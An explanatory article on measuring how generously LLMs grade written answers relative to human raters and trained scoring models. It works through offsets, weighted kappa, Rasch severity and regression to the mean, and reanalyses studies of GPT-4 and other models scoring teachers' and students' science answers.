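# How generously language models grade written answers, compared with human raters and trained scoring models

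## What it means for a grader to be lenient or severe

Automated scoring uses software to mark answers that test-takers write in their own words, from a single sentence to a full essay. Research on it began in the 1960s, and software has long scored essays in two large international tests, the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Most of these systems needed a set of answers that humans had already scored. Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can mark without one, so a teacher can simply paste in the question, the scoring criteria and a student's answer, and ask for a mark.

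A grader is lenient if it tends to give higher marks than a reference, such as human raters scoring the same answers, and severe if it tends to give lower ones. A uniform shift in marks does not affect how students rank, but it can change who passes, which course a student is placed in, or what class of degree they receive.

Published comparisons disagree on whether LLMs grade leniently or severely. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models, tasks and raters, and some from how the comparisons are calculated. The usual agreement statistics don't show whether one grader scores higher or lower than another, and the same grader can look lenient in one classroom and severe in another.

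### Where each kind of grader gets its standard

A rubric gives the written criteria for each score, but those criteria alone rarely determine how good an essay must be to get a 4.

Human raters learn what standard to apply largely from other raters. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's examinations regulator Ofqual, Williamson (2026) describes how this works in the country's high-stakes examinations. Markers train on the mark scheme, align their judgement with the principal examiner's, and are then monitored statistically during live marking. The research she reviews also suggests that markers have mental pictures of what each level of performance looks like, and use these alongside the written criteria.

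A trained scorer is a statistical or machine-learning model that researchers fit to answers humans have already marked. RSMTool is a software package for building such models. In its most common use, researchers turn each human-scored essay into numbers, such as its length or the complexity of its vocabulary. They fit a regression that predicts the human score from those numbers, then check it on essays they held back. A 4 from this model means roughly that the raters gave about 4 to essays with these features. Because the fitting minimises the gap between the model's scores and the raters', the model's average is close to theirs, whether they were generous or strict.

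An LLM grader works from a prompt. In the zero-shot case, the prompt contains instructions but no scored examples, so the model's standard for a typical 4 comes from its general training and the wording of the rubric. According to Williamson's comparison of the systems, a prompted LLM does not pick up the biases of local markers, as a trained scorer can, but it may carry biases from other training data that its users cannot fully specify, and it may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. Zero-shot grading also does not tie the level of the model's marks to the level local raters use. Users can tie the two together by putting scored examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on human-marked answers and in effect makes it a trained scorer.

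### Five essays and three machines

Suppose human raters give five essays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and three machines mark the same essays. The first scores every essay one point lower than the humans did, the second scores every essay one point higher, and the third halves each human score's distance from the middle.

| | Human | One point off | One point on | Half the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
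| Essay 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Essay 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Essay 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Essay 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Essay 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Offset | | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correlation with human | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared error | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The offset is the average machine mark minus the average human mark on the same answers, so a positive offset means the machine is lenient. To compare offsets between a ten-point scale and a hundred-point one, researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD) of the human marks, which measures how far those marks typically lie from their average. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics* lists the result as the standardised mean difference. For the machine that takes a point off, this difference is −1 divided by an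 SD of 1.41, or about −0.7.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together along a straight line, with 1 as the maximum. The calculation subtracts each grader's mean from that grader's marks, so a machine that gives every essay one point less than the humans do, or five points less, still correlates perfectly with them. Correlations and rankings therefore don't measure severity. Sunkavalli (2026) starts from this point in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of LLM essay graders.

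Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard agreement statistic in this field, does react to an offset. It corrects for chance agreement and penalises each disagreement by its square, so that a two-point miss costs four times as much as a one-point miss. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. RSMTool computes it as

QWK = 2 × covariance ÷ (human variance + machine variance + offset²)

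where variance is the SD squared and covariance is the correlation times the two SDs. The offset enters only as a square, so a point too harsh and a point too generous lower QWK equally. Unequal spreads lower it as well. All three machines in the table reach 0.80, although one is harsh throughout, one generous throughout, and the last has no offset at all. Looser statistics conceal even more. The machine that takes a point off never once gives the human mark, yet it scores 100% on "exact plus adjacent" agreement, which counts any mark within one point as a match.

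### A grader both generous and harsh

The machine with half the spread shows compression: marks squeezed towards the middle, so that weak work gets too much and strong work too little. To see how compression mixes with an ordinary offset, it helps to split the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between machine and human marks, into its parts:

mean squared error = offset² + (machine SD − human SD)² + 2 × machine SD × human SD × (1 − correlation)

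*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), a machine-learning paper on regression models, gives the proof. Each error is the offset plus a remainder. The remainder is the machine mark's distance from the machine mean minus the human mark's distance from the human mean. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes because distances from a mean average to zero. This leaves the squared offset plus the variance of the remainder. That variance equals the machine variance plus the human variance minus twice the covariance, which can be rearranged to give the last two terms. The three terms measure errors in the level, spread and order of the machine's marks.

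Suppose human percentage marks average 60 with an SD of 10, machine marks average 64 with an SD of 5, and the two correlate at 0.5. The offset is +4 marks, or 0.4 human SDs. The mean squared error is 91, of which 16 comes from the offset, 25 from the difference in spread and 50 from the imperfect correlation. The typical error is therefore about 9.5 marks, and QWK is 0.35. The offset, which would be quoted as "leniency", accounts for less than a fifth of the squared error.

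The average machine mark for essays at a given human mark follows a line whose slope is the correlation between the two sets of marks, times the standard deviation of the machine marks, divided by that of the human marks. Here the slope is 0.5 × 5 ÷ 10, or 0.25, so an essay that humans mark ten points higher than another gets, on average, only 2.5 more points from the machine.

| Human mark | Average machine mark | Difference |
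|---|---|---|
| 40 | 59 | +19 |
| 50 | 61.5 | +11.5 |
| 60 | 64 | +4 |
| 70 | 66.5 | −3.5 |
| 80 | 69 | −11 |

The difference changes sign at a human mark of about 65. If the same line holds in two different classes, the machine would be 11.5 marks lenient on average in a weak class that humans would average at 50, and about 7 marks severe in a strong class that they would average at 75. Two researchers who each studied one class would publish opposite findings about the same machine, and both would have measured correctly. Such a slope is plausible, since *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reports slopes between 0.25 and 0.30 for three LLMs.

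"Score inflation" also needs care because it can mean a positive offset for a whole cohort or for one specified part of the scale. In this example, marks below 65 are inflated and marks above 65 are deflated.

Subtracting four marks from every machine mark removes the offset and cuts the mean squared error from 91 to 75, but an essay that humans mark at 40 still gets 55 on average. Stretching the machine's marks until their SD also reaches 10 eliminates the spread term but doubles the order term, from 50 to 100, because it enlarges every misjudgement too. The machine's marks then have a distribution similar to that of the human marks, but are further from them essay by essay.

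### Severity in logits

A raw offset is easy to interpret when every grader marks every answer. In large examinations that seldom happens, and a rater with a low average may be strict or may simply have drawn weak scripts. The many-facet Rasch model separates these possibilities. In one common form it reads

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

On the left, Pₖ is the probability that an answer gets score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gets the score just below. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score over the lower, and the natural logarithm of those odds is measured in logits. On the right, θ is the writer's ability, α is the rater's severity, δ is the task's difficulty, and τₖ is a threshold for how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k. Ability raises the odds of the higher score, and the other three terms lower them. Because the terms add, writers, raters and tasks are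 all measured on the same scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the same equation for hate speech labels, with the hatefulness of a comment in place of the writer's ability.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) gives the formula for converting logits into probabilities, for a more general version of the model. If the right-hand side sums to x and an answer gets one of two adjacent scores, the chance that it gets the higher one is eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ). Suppose a rater is evenly split between a 3 and a 4, so that x is 0 and the chance of a 4 is 50%. A rater one logit more severe would give the 4 only 27% of the time. One logit makes less difference when the decision is less close. Where the first rater would give the 4 in 80% of cases, the stricter one would give it in 60%, and 95% would fall to 87%.

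In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), two certified raters and ten LLMs of the 2022–2025 generations scored four short pieces by each of thirty American college students of Chinese, on a scale from 0 to 6. The LLMs first received training prompts with scored examples. For overall scores, the two humans had severities of −0.20 and −0.81, a difference of between a third and a half of a point in raw marks, depending on the task. The LLMs ranged from −0.37 for ChatGPT 3.5, the most lenient, to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0, the strictest. Where the stricter human is evenly split between two adjacent scores, the more generous human would give the higher one about 65% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 about 19% of the time.

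These figures can mislead because a positive value means a severe rater, whereas a positive offset means a lenient one. The software also centres the severities on zero across the raters in the analysis, so each value is relative to that panel. Adding or dropping a few strict models would change the other raters' values.

The model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, as Mignemi and colleagues note, and it gives each rater one severity for the whole scale. This matters for LLMs because a grader that over-marks weak essays and under-marks strong ones can get a severity near zero. Signs of this compression appear in the fit statistics, which compare the variation in a rater's scores with the variation the model predicts. The expected value is 1, and Jiao and colleagues read anything under 0.7 as a possible sign of centrality, a tendency to score near the middle of the scale.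 Both of their human raters had values of about 0.6 for overall scores.

### How far human markers agree

Although the two raters in that study held the same certification and used the same rubric, the QWK between them ranged from 0.57 on one task to 0.87 on another. Raters commonly disagree a good deal about open-ended answers, and how much they disagree depends on the subject.

The largest body of evidence comes from England, where examination boards check their markers with "seeds". These are responses for which senior examiners have already agreed a "definitive mark", and which other examiners then mark without knowing that they are tests. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira gathered about 16.4 million marking events from summer 2017, nearly all of them from seeds. They used the differences between examiners' marks and definitive marks to estimate how likely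 a candidate was to receive the grade that the definitive marks would have given. The probability was 0.96 in one mathematics qualification and 0.52 in one English language and literature qualification. In every qualification, the probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95. Ofqual has since summed up its research by describing marking as generally good and comparable in consistency with marking in other systems.

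University marking is less standardized. Corsi and colleagues cite older British correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers across compulsory units of psychology degrees, and 0.47 to 0.72 for blind paired marking of university examination answers. For American school essays, Sunkavalli found correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between two trained raters, though the same pairs differed in average severity by only about 1% of the score range. It seems that good training can align two raters' averages far better than their marks on a given essay. An offset from a well-trained panel is therefore fairly reliable even when the individual marks are noisy, while an offset from a single lecturer could just as easily reflect the lecturer's own severity.

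The human mark is not necessarily the correct one. Williamson distinguishes a definitive mark, which is the most senior examiner's judgement, from an objectively correct mark, which exists for a multiple-choice question but often not for an essay. Where a range of marks is legitimate, she prefers the term "agreement" with the senior examiner to "accuracy". Rhead and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the boards record only one legitimate mark per response, and that counting the others would raise the probabilities they report. They add that when most examiners settle on a mark other than the definitive one, the definitive one may be wrong. So if a machine has an offset of +4, it gives four marks more than the humans did, but we can't tell from the offset alone whether the machine was generous or the humans were strict.

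Statisticians can correct for some of the error in human marks. Classical test theory treats each mark as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in marks that comes from true scores. If two humans mark at least a sample of the answers, the size of their disagreements gives an estimate of the error. RSMTool uses this estimate to calculate how well a machine predicts the true score, rather than one rater's mark. The method assumes that the raters' errors are random, so if both raters are hard on spelling or lenient toward long essays, that shared bias is counted as part of the true score.

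### Regression to the mean

Random error in human marks can also make a machine seem to compress scores more than it does. Researchers usually look for compression by sorting essays by their human mark and then comparing how the machine scored the low and high groups. Most essays in the low group are weak, but some are there because they were marked too harshly by chance, so the group's true quality is on average better than its marks. The high group includes some essays that were marked too generously, so its true quality is on average worse than its marks. Any second marker, human or machine, will therefore tend to score both groups closer to the middle.

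If human marks again average 60 with an SD of 10 and reliability is 0.5, essays that a human marked at 40 have an average true score of 50, and essays marked at 80 have an average true score of 70. A perfect machine that returned every essay's true score would therefore appear to over-mark the weaker essays by ten marks and under-mark the stronger ones by ten. A second human marker with the same standard would show the same pattern. The correlation between two such markers' marks equals the reliability, so the British psychology figures give a sense of the range. At a reliability of 0.93, the apparent over-marking of essays marked at 40 is about one and a half marks, and at 0.47 it is nearly eleven.

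Sorting the essays by machine mark instead of human mark can make the pattern disappear. In the worked example, where the machine had a mean of 64 and an SD of 5, the average human mark rises with the machine mark along a line with a slope of 0.5 × 10 ÷ 5 = 1. Essays that the machine marks at 59 have a human average of 55, and essays that it marks at 69 have a human average of 65, so the grader is four marks lenient at every level. When the same essays are sorted by human mark, the grader is 19 marks too generous at the low end and 11 too harsh at the high end.

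When neither of two measures can be taken as the truth, the statisticians Bland and Altman advise plotting the difference between them against their average, according to *Statistical considerations in a systematic review of proxy measures of clinical behaviour*. This treats both graders alike, but *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* cautions that such a plot shows a trend whenever the two measures have unequal spreads, and error widens the spread of human marks. If human marks have an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.5, the true scores have an SD of about 7, so even a machine that gave every answer its true score would look compressed on this plot. The machine in the worked example, with an SD of 5, has a narrower spread than the true scores, but the gap is much smaller than the raw comparison of 5 with 10 suggests. Telling real compression from this artefact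 requires a second human mark whose errors are independent of the first, and Sunkavalli used this method to test for it.

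## Science teachers' written analyses scored by three humans, a trained classifier and GPT-4

In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025) compared the severity of three human raters, a trained scorer and GPT-4 on a single scale. GPT-4 was the most lenient of the five. The trained scorer was the strictest, but it stayed fairly close to the humans on both questions in the test. GPT-4 was moderately lenient on one question and appears to have given credit to almost everyone on the other.

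### What the teachers wrote

Pedagogical content knowledge is what teachers know about making a subject understandable to learners, beyond knowing the subject itself. To measure it, researchers showed 187 American science teachers three short clips of other people's lessons. In one, a fourth-grade class discussed air resistance. In the other two, fifth-graders tried to explain why water forms on the outside of a cold soda can, and worked out what had happened in a distillation experiment. After each clip, the teachers wrote two answers, one about what they noticed in the students' ideas and one about what they noticed in how the teacher responded to those ideas. Each answer received a score of 0 or 1.

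*A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment* (Zhai, Haudek and colleagues, 2021) describes the rubrics. Answers to the student-thinking question had to refer to the students' thinking and connect it to topic-specific scientific vocabulary. Answers to the teacher-response question had to make an observation about how the teacher responded to the students' thinking and discuss a purpose for that response.

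Two answers about the soda-can lesson show what the teacher-response rubric rewards. The first, which had a human score of 0, began "Yikes! I tried to follow the teacher in this lesson about condensation", and its writer complained that the teacher had left many ideas for the students to work out themselves. The second, which had a human score of 1, described how the teacher kept asking questions to push the students towards the idea that water vapour condenses into droplets as it cools next to the can. It also said that she often told students they were on the right track, then asked more questions to try to correct their misconceptions. Both answers mention the science and something the teacher did, but only the second gives a purpose for what she did.

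The human raters found this distinction hard to apply consistently. Kappa between pairs of raters was 0.87 to 0.88 on the student-thinking question but only 0.43 to 0.52 on the teacher-response question. (With only two possible scores, quadratic weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.) Zhai and colleagues suspect that raters agreed less on the teacher-response answers because there are many reasonable ways to respond to a student's idea. Agreement was probably also lower because raters often have to infer a purpose, whereas they can check for scientific vocabulary by looking for words like "condensation".

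### Five graders on one scale

Both papers are about construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being tested. For example, a physics question about refrigerators puts students who have never used one at a disadvantage unrelated to physics. The researchers looked for three sources of it in the video test. Some clips may be harder to write about than others, some raters may be stricter than others, and a rater may be stricter about one clip than about the rest.

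To separate these, Yang and colleagues used a version of the many-facet Rasch model with an extra term for each combination of rater and clip, and fitted it separately to each question. They add the rater term, so a higher value means a more lenient rater, even though they call it "severity". Zhai and colleagues subtract the same term in their 2021 paper, so a higher value there means a stricter rater.

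The table gives each grader's 2025 estimate in logits, along with the chance that the grader would credit an answer that the average human would credit half the time. The average human's estimate is the mean of the three human estimates.

| Grader | Student thinking: estimate | Chance of credit | Teacher response: estimate | Chance of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human BD | −0.23 | 50% | −0.69 | 55% |
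| Human AG | −0.28 | 49% | −1.27 | 41% |
| Human ZB | −0.23 | 50% | −0.70 | 55% |
| Trained classifier | −0.37 | 47% | −1.60 | 33% |
| GPT-4 | +0.93 | 76% | +5.19 | over 99% |

On student thinking, GPT-4 was 1.2 logits more lenient than the average human, a noticeable but ordinary difference. On teacher response, the gap was 6.1 logits, which means GPT-4 would give credit about 96% of the time to an answer that the average human would credit 5% of the time.

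The classifier was much closer to the humans than GPT-4 was, differing from them by 0.1 and 0.7 logits. On teacher response, it was about 0.3 logits stricter than AG, the strictest human, who was nearly 0.6 logits stricter than the other two. Given that spread among the humans, a fourth human rater could plausibly have been as strict as the classifier.

Yang and colleagues do not report what share of answers each grader credited, but the raw offset can be estimated using the human counts from Zhai and colleagues. Pooled over raters and clips, the humans gave credit in about 58% of cases on student thinking and 39% on teacher response. The rough pass rates below combine those rates with the 2025 estimates of how widely the teachers' abilities vary, and assume that those abilities follow a bell curve.

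| Grader | Student thinking | Teacher response |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 58% | 39% |
| Trained classifier | about 57% | about 31% |
| GPT-4 | about 70% | about 95% |

GPT-4's offset was probably around +12 percentage points on one question and +56 on the other. Besides being lenient, scores with a 95% pass rate hardly distinguish one teacher from another.

Most of the variance due to raters also comes from GPT-4. That variance rose from 0.25 on student thinking to 6.34 on teacher response, nearly as much as the 7.08 due to the teachers themselves. Without GPT-4, the variance of the other four raters' estimates is about 0.004 on student thinking and 0.2 on teacher response. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise to the more interpretive nature of the teacher response question, and call for stronger rater training as well as statistical adjustment. The humans did diverge more on that question,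 as Zhai and colleagues had already found with human scores alone, but far less than the figure of 6.34 suggests.

The machines' severity also varied less from clip to clip than the humans' did. On teacher response, for example, a rater whom Zhai and colleagues call Emer credited 42% of answers about the air-resistance lesson and 23% about the soda can, while another, Lacie, credited 42% and 48%. GPT-4's steadiness is less impressive than it sounds, because it credited nearly every answer and so had little room to vary.

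### How far to trust the estimates

The model treats the five graders as a random sample from a larger population of graders whose severities follow a bell curve. Three people, one classifier and one LLM are not a sample from any identifiable population, so the rater variance has no clear meaning beyond this group. The assumption also pulls each grader's estimate towards zero, but the pull should be slight with hundreds of answers per grader, and it would understate GPT-4's leniency rather than create it. On teacher response, the software estimated the variance between clips as exactly zero. Zhai and colleagues had found small but statistically significant differences in difficulty between the same clips, so the estimate is probably zero because three clips are too few to measure the variance well.

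A more worrying possibility is that Yang and colleagues fed the model the scores that the human raters settled on after discussing their disagreements. That would have made the humans look artificially alike and both machines artificially unusual. However, the original disagreements seem to have survived into the 2025 data. In the 2021 analysis, which used different software and no machine scores, Emer was about 0.6 logits stricter than the other two raters on teacher response and about 0.06 stricter on student thinking. In the 2025 analysis AG, who is presumably the same person, was stricter by about 0.6 and 0.05.

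Yang and colleagues write that all three human raters scored every answer, whereas Zhai and colleagues, describing the same data, write that two raters scored each one. Yang and colleagues also report log-likelihoods of −2,548 and −2,158, which are worse than coin-tossing would give. A log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the scores that actually occurred, so values closer to zero are better. With 187 teachers, three clips and five graders, there would be at most 2,805 scores per question, and tossing a coin for each would give a log-likelihood of about −1,944. Either more scores went into the models than the paper describes or the printed figures contain an error. I would not expect this to reverse a six-logit gap, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact values.

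### How a classifier can be strict without being biased

Zhai, Haudek and colleagues (2020) had already compared machine and human scores on this assessment in *Evaluation of construct-irrelevant variance yielded by machine and human scoring*. Yang and colleagues report that this earlier study also found the machine stricter than the human raters and less sensitive to differences between clips. The newer paper reanalyses existing data, so the agreement between the two shows that the result holds under a different analysis, but it is not an independent replication.

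The classifier was strict but still agreed reasonably well with the human scores. Its kappa with them was 0.805 on student thinking, a little lower than between pairs of humans, and 0.570 on teacher response, higher than between pairs of humans. Trained scorers don't always do this well on similar tests. *Automated Scoring of Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Wahlen, Kuhn and colleagues, 2020) trained one on answers from 852 student teachers, trainees and practising teachers, most of them in economics. Its weighted kappa with the human scores averaged 0.64, compared with 0.89 between two humans.

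A trained scorer that is stricter than its human raters is still a little odd, because training normally carries over the raters' general severity. Wahlen and colleagues describe an experiment by Wind and others in which an essay-scoring engine was trained on sets of human scores that differed in severity. The human averages ranged from 1.75 to 2.76 across the sets, and the engine's averages ranged from 1.75 to 2.75.

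One possible reason is that the classifier missed good answers that were worded unusually, which would lower its scores. Wahlen and colleagues cite Mark Shermis's explanation for why scoring software did worse than humans in a large trial of short-answer scoring: people can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and software can easily overlook wordings that human raters recognise with ease.

The step that turns a probability into a score may be another reason, though the study did not test this. Many classifiers estimate the probability that an answer deserves credit, then award a 1 if it is above 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 answers into three groups, and its probabilities are exactly right.

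| Answers | Chance that each deserves credit | Number that deserve credit | Number credited at a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.90 | 180 | 200 |
| 250 | 0.40 | 100 | 0 |
| 550 | 0.05 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Total: 1,000 | | about 308 | 200 |

About 308 answers deserve credit but only 200 get it, even though the probabilities are unbiased. Most of the shortfall comes from the 250 doubtful answers. Each is more likely than not to be inadequate, so the classifier rejects them all, including about 100 that are good enough.

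Lowering the classifier's cut-off to 0.3 would make it credit 450 answers, well above the correct total of about 308, and would raise its mistakes from about 148 to about 198. The cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on individual answers therefore credits too few answers overall. Anyone who only needs the average can add up the classifier's probabilities instead, which gives the correct total.

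A cut-off can also make a classifier lenient. If the doubtful answers each had a 0.6 chance of deserving credit, all 250 would get it but only about 150 would deserve it. In general, a cut-off overcounts the more likely verdict among doubtful cases, especially when there are many.

The pattern in the science teachers' scores fits this explanation reasonably well. On teacher response, where humans gave credit less than half the time and the answers were hard to classify, the classifier was 0.7 logits stricter than the average human. On student thinking, where credit was more common and the scoring clearer, it was only 0.1 logits stricter. The classifier could also produce this pattern by missing some wordings that humans credited. Adding up its probabilities for answers it had not trained on would distinguish the two explanations. If the total matched the number of answers that humans credited,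 the cut-off would explain the strictness, and if the total was lower, the probabilities were too low even before the cut-off was applied.

### Why GPT-4 credited so much

Yang and colleagues suggest that LLMs may apply scoring criteria more flexibly because they represent meaning more broadly, while traditional classifiers depend on fixed features and patterns. They add that nobody yet fully understands why the differences arise. Flexibility explains GPT-4's gap with the classifier better than its gap with the humans, because human raters can also recognise a good answer in unusual words, yet they rejected about 60% of the teacher-response answers.

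The prompt may have mattered more. It restated the rubric and gave three scored examples with short justifications. It also told GPT-4 to look for relevant cues, such as references to student ideas or teacher responses, and check that they matched scientific concepts or teaching moves. Almost any answer to the teacher-response question will contain such a reference, because the question asks for one. If GPT-4 gave credit for the cue without requiring a purpose, it would have passed nearly every answer, quite possibly including the "Yikes!" one. On student thinking, the check against scientific concepts would still have screened out answers with no science in them.

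This is a guess. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 return a brief explanation with every score. The paper does not analyse these explanations, but reading a few dozen would show whether GPT-4 was checking for a purpose.

The 0-or-1 scale probably increased the offset. A grader that must choose between 0 and 1 would give full credit to every answer it judged slightly more likely than not to satisfy the rubric. Allowing half marks might have made the offset much smaller.

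These results come from one model, GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and one prompt per question. GPT-4's leniency differed greatly between the two questions. The teachers and clips were the same in both, but the question, rubric and scored examples changed. A single figure for "GPT-4's leniency" would mean little even within this study. The results also show that three scored examples are not always enough to bring an LLM to the local standard.

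The evidence that LLMs are generally lenient is also weaker than the citations suggest. Yang and colleagues say their result is consistent with earlier work showing that LLMs tend to give higher scores and align better with human judgement, citing *Rank-Then-Score* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2025). But Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their models on human-scored Chinese and English essays, so those models are trained scorers, and they measured success by QWK, which cannot show whether a grader is lenient or severe. On alignment with human judgement, Yang and colleagues' own estimates put the classifier much closer than GPT-4 to the human raters.

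Rachmatullah, Tayde and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring large language model's capabilities in identifying science teacher PCK*, later cited Yang and colleagues, among others, for the general claim that LLMs are often more lenient than supervised models. Their own experiments don't test this claim. For written answers from 115 science teachers, they used classifiers trained on 188 sets of AI-generated responses that humans had scored. They prompted an LLM directly only for a separate collection of 53 lesson plans, and they report how often it agreed with the human coders but not which gave higher marks.

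## Short science answers: which ideas a model credits that a human would not

Some science assessments record a separate yes or no for each idea a student might express, instead of giving the answer a single mark. Researchers can then look for ideas that a model credits and a human would not. A grader that finds too many ideas isn't always lenient, because some of the listed ideas are misconceptions, and finding too many of those is harsh.

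### Nine ideas in a thousand explanations

*Large Language Model and Traditional Machine Learning Scoring of Evolutionary Explanations* (Pan and Nehm, 2025) tested several LLMs and a trained scorer, EvoGrader, on 1,000 of undergraduates' explanations of evolutionary change. One student, for example, had to explain why a plant contains pulegone, a chemical its ancestors lacked. Experts had already checked every explanation for nine ideas. Six were scientific: variation, heritability, competition, limited resources, differential survival or reproduction, and non-adaptive causes. Three were misconceptions: that species adapt because individuals gradually acclimatise, that organisms pass on the effects of using or not using a body part, and that traits appear because organisms need them.

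EvoGrader has a separate classifier for each idea, which uses the words in an explanation and largely ignores their order. Its developers trained it on 10,270 explanations that humans had scored. The LLMs received the published rubric for one idea at a time and no scored examples. EvoGrader made 160 errors in 9,000 decisions, while GPT-4o, the best of the LLMs, made 703. (The accuracies printed for the separate ideas imply 162 and 680.) Among the other LLMs, larger models were not always more accurate. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

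EvoGrader's lead may be somewhat inflated. It got all 1,000 decisions right on two of the ideas, and Pan and Nehm do not say whether its training set included any of the test explanations.

### False detections and missed ideas

The error counts don't show whether students got too much credit or too little. A score comes out too high when a model detects a correct idea that isn't there or misses a misconception, and too low when it misses a correct idea or detects a misconception that isn't there. If GPT-4o's 703 errors had split evenly between raising and lowering scores, the class average would have stayed the same, but 100 errors in one direction would have changed it.

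Pan and Nehm do not report the direction of the errors, but their other figures partly reveal it. Precision is the share of a grader's detections that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Pan and Nehm calculate each twice, once for "present" and once for "absent", and print the average. Together with the accuracy, these averages determine the two error counts but not which count belongs to which kind of error, because swapping "present" and "absent" would produce the same figures. Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, was right only 30.7% of the time on the acclimation misconception. Its figures imply about 689 errors in one direction and 4 in the other.

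To tell whether a model credited an idea the experts did not, or missed one they did, we have to assume that each idea was absent more often than it was present. This is safe for the rarest ideas, since it implies that about 2% of students mentioned competition and 10% expressed the acclimation misconception, rather than 98% and 90%. The pulegone explanation, whose scores Pan and Nehm print, also fits the assumption, because all six LLMs detected acclimation in it and the experts did not. The assumption is less certain for variation, but the errors there were about evenly split, so the direction matters little. It does not help with differential survival, because about half the explanations contained that idea. GPT-4o made roughly 120 errors in one direction and 30 in the other on differential survival, but the paper does not give enough information to tell which was which.

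The table gives the approximate counts for the other eight ideas.

| Idea | GPT-4o: falsely detected | GPT-4o: missed | Gemma 2: falsely detected | Gemma 2: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | 34 | 33 | 39 | 37 |
| Heritability | 18 | 32 | 43 | 12 |
| Competition | 2 | 0 | 186 | 0 |
| Limited resources | 53 | 7 | 384 | 6 |
| Non-adaptive causes | 15 | 4 | 63 | 5 |
| *Misconception:* acclimation | 142 | 28 | 689 | 4 |
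| *Misconception:* use and disuse | 30 | 7 | 234 | 3 |
| *Misconception:* need | 90 | 35 | 513 | 2 |

Gemma 2 detected nearly all the scientific ideas and misconceptions too often. Whether that makes it lenient depends on how a teacher scores the answers. If the teacher counts only the six scientific ideas, Gemma 2 would credit each student with between 0.5 and 0.8 ideas too many, depending on the direction of its errors on differential survival. If the teacher also subtracts a point for each misconception, Gemma 2 would score each student between 0.6 and 0.9 points too low.

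GPT-4o showed a similar but milder pattern. It was generous about limited resources, slightly strict about heritability, and far too ready to find misconceptions. If each misconception lost a point, its average score would be 0.06 to 0.24 points too low. On acclimation it was right 83% of the time, while a program that always answered "absent" would have been right about 90% of the time.

Other models were generous on some ideas and strict on others. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 falsely credited competition about 723 times, when only about 20 explanations mentioned it. It missed limited resources about 77 times and falsely credited them about 30 times. EvoGrader's few errors were mostly misses. Excluding differential survival, it missed about 48 scientific ideas and falsely credited about 9, so it was very slightly strict, like the trained classifier that scored the science teachers.

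In the pulegone explanation, the student wrote that plants with the mutated genes would outlive those without them and that, after generations of reproduction, all the plants would contain the chemical. GPT-4o credited heritability and competition, and the experts credited neither. Both ideas might follow from what the student wrote, but the student didn't quite state either.

### Working out leniency from precision and recall

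Many papers on short-answer grading report precision and recall but no offset. For answers that either get credit or don't, the offset follows from a simple identity:

recall = correctly awarded credits ÷ credits deserved

precision = correctly awarded credits ÷ credits awarded

Dividing the first by the second cancels the correctly awarded credits and leaves

recall ÷ precision = credits awarded ÷ credits deserved

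A ratio above 1 means the grader gave too many credits, and a ratio below 1 means it gave too few. "Deserved" means only that the human reference gave credit. For a misconception, the ratio compares detections with real cases, so a value above 1 means the grader was too harsh.

Recall divided by precision equals the ratio of detections to real cases only if both figures describe the credited class. This doesn't hold for averages over both classes, which many papers report, including Pan and Nehm's. For acclimation, Gemma 2's averaged recall is 0.597 and its averaged precision is 0.552. Their ratio is 1.08, which would mean the model over-reported the misconception by 8%. The reconstructed counts for "present" alone give a recall of 0.96 (97 of 101 real cases) and a precision of 0.12 (97 of 786 detections), a ratio of 7.8.

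Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three LLMs score 996 answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection of students' science answers labeled correct or incorrect. Each model rated every answer three times, scoring five aspects from 0 to 4, such as whether the answer covered the required concepts and whether it contradicted the reference answer. An answer counted as correct if its average rating was at least 3. The published figures imply that about 251 of the answers deserved credit.

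| Model | Recall | Precision | Credits awarded ÷ deserved | Credits awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.692 | 0.692 | 1.00 | about 251 |
| DeepSeek | 0.708 | 0.673 | 1.05 | about 264 |
| Qianwen | 0.500 | 0.740 | 0.68 | about 169 |

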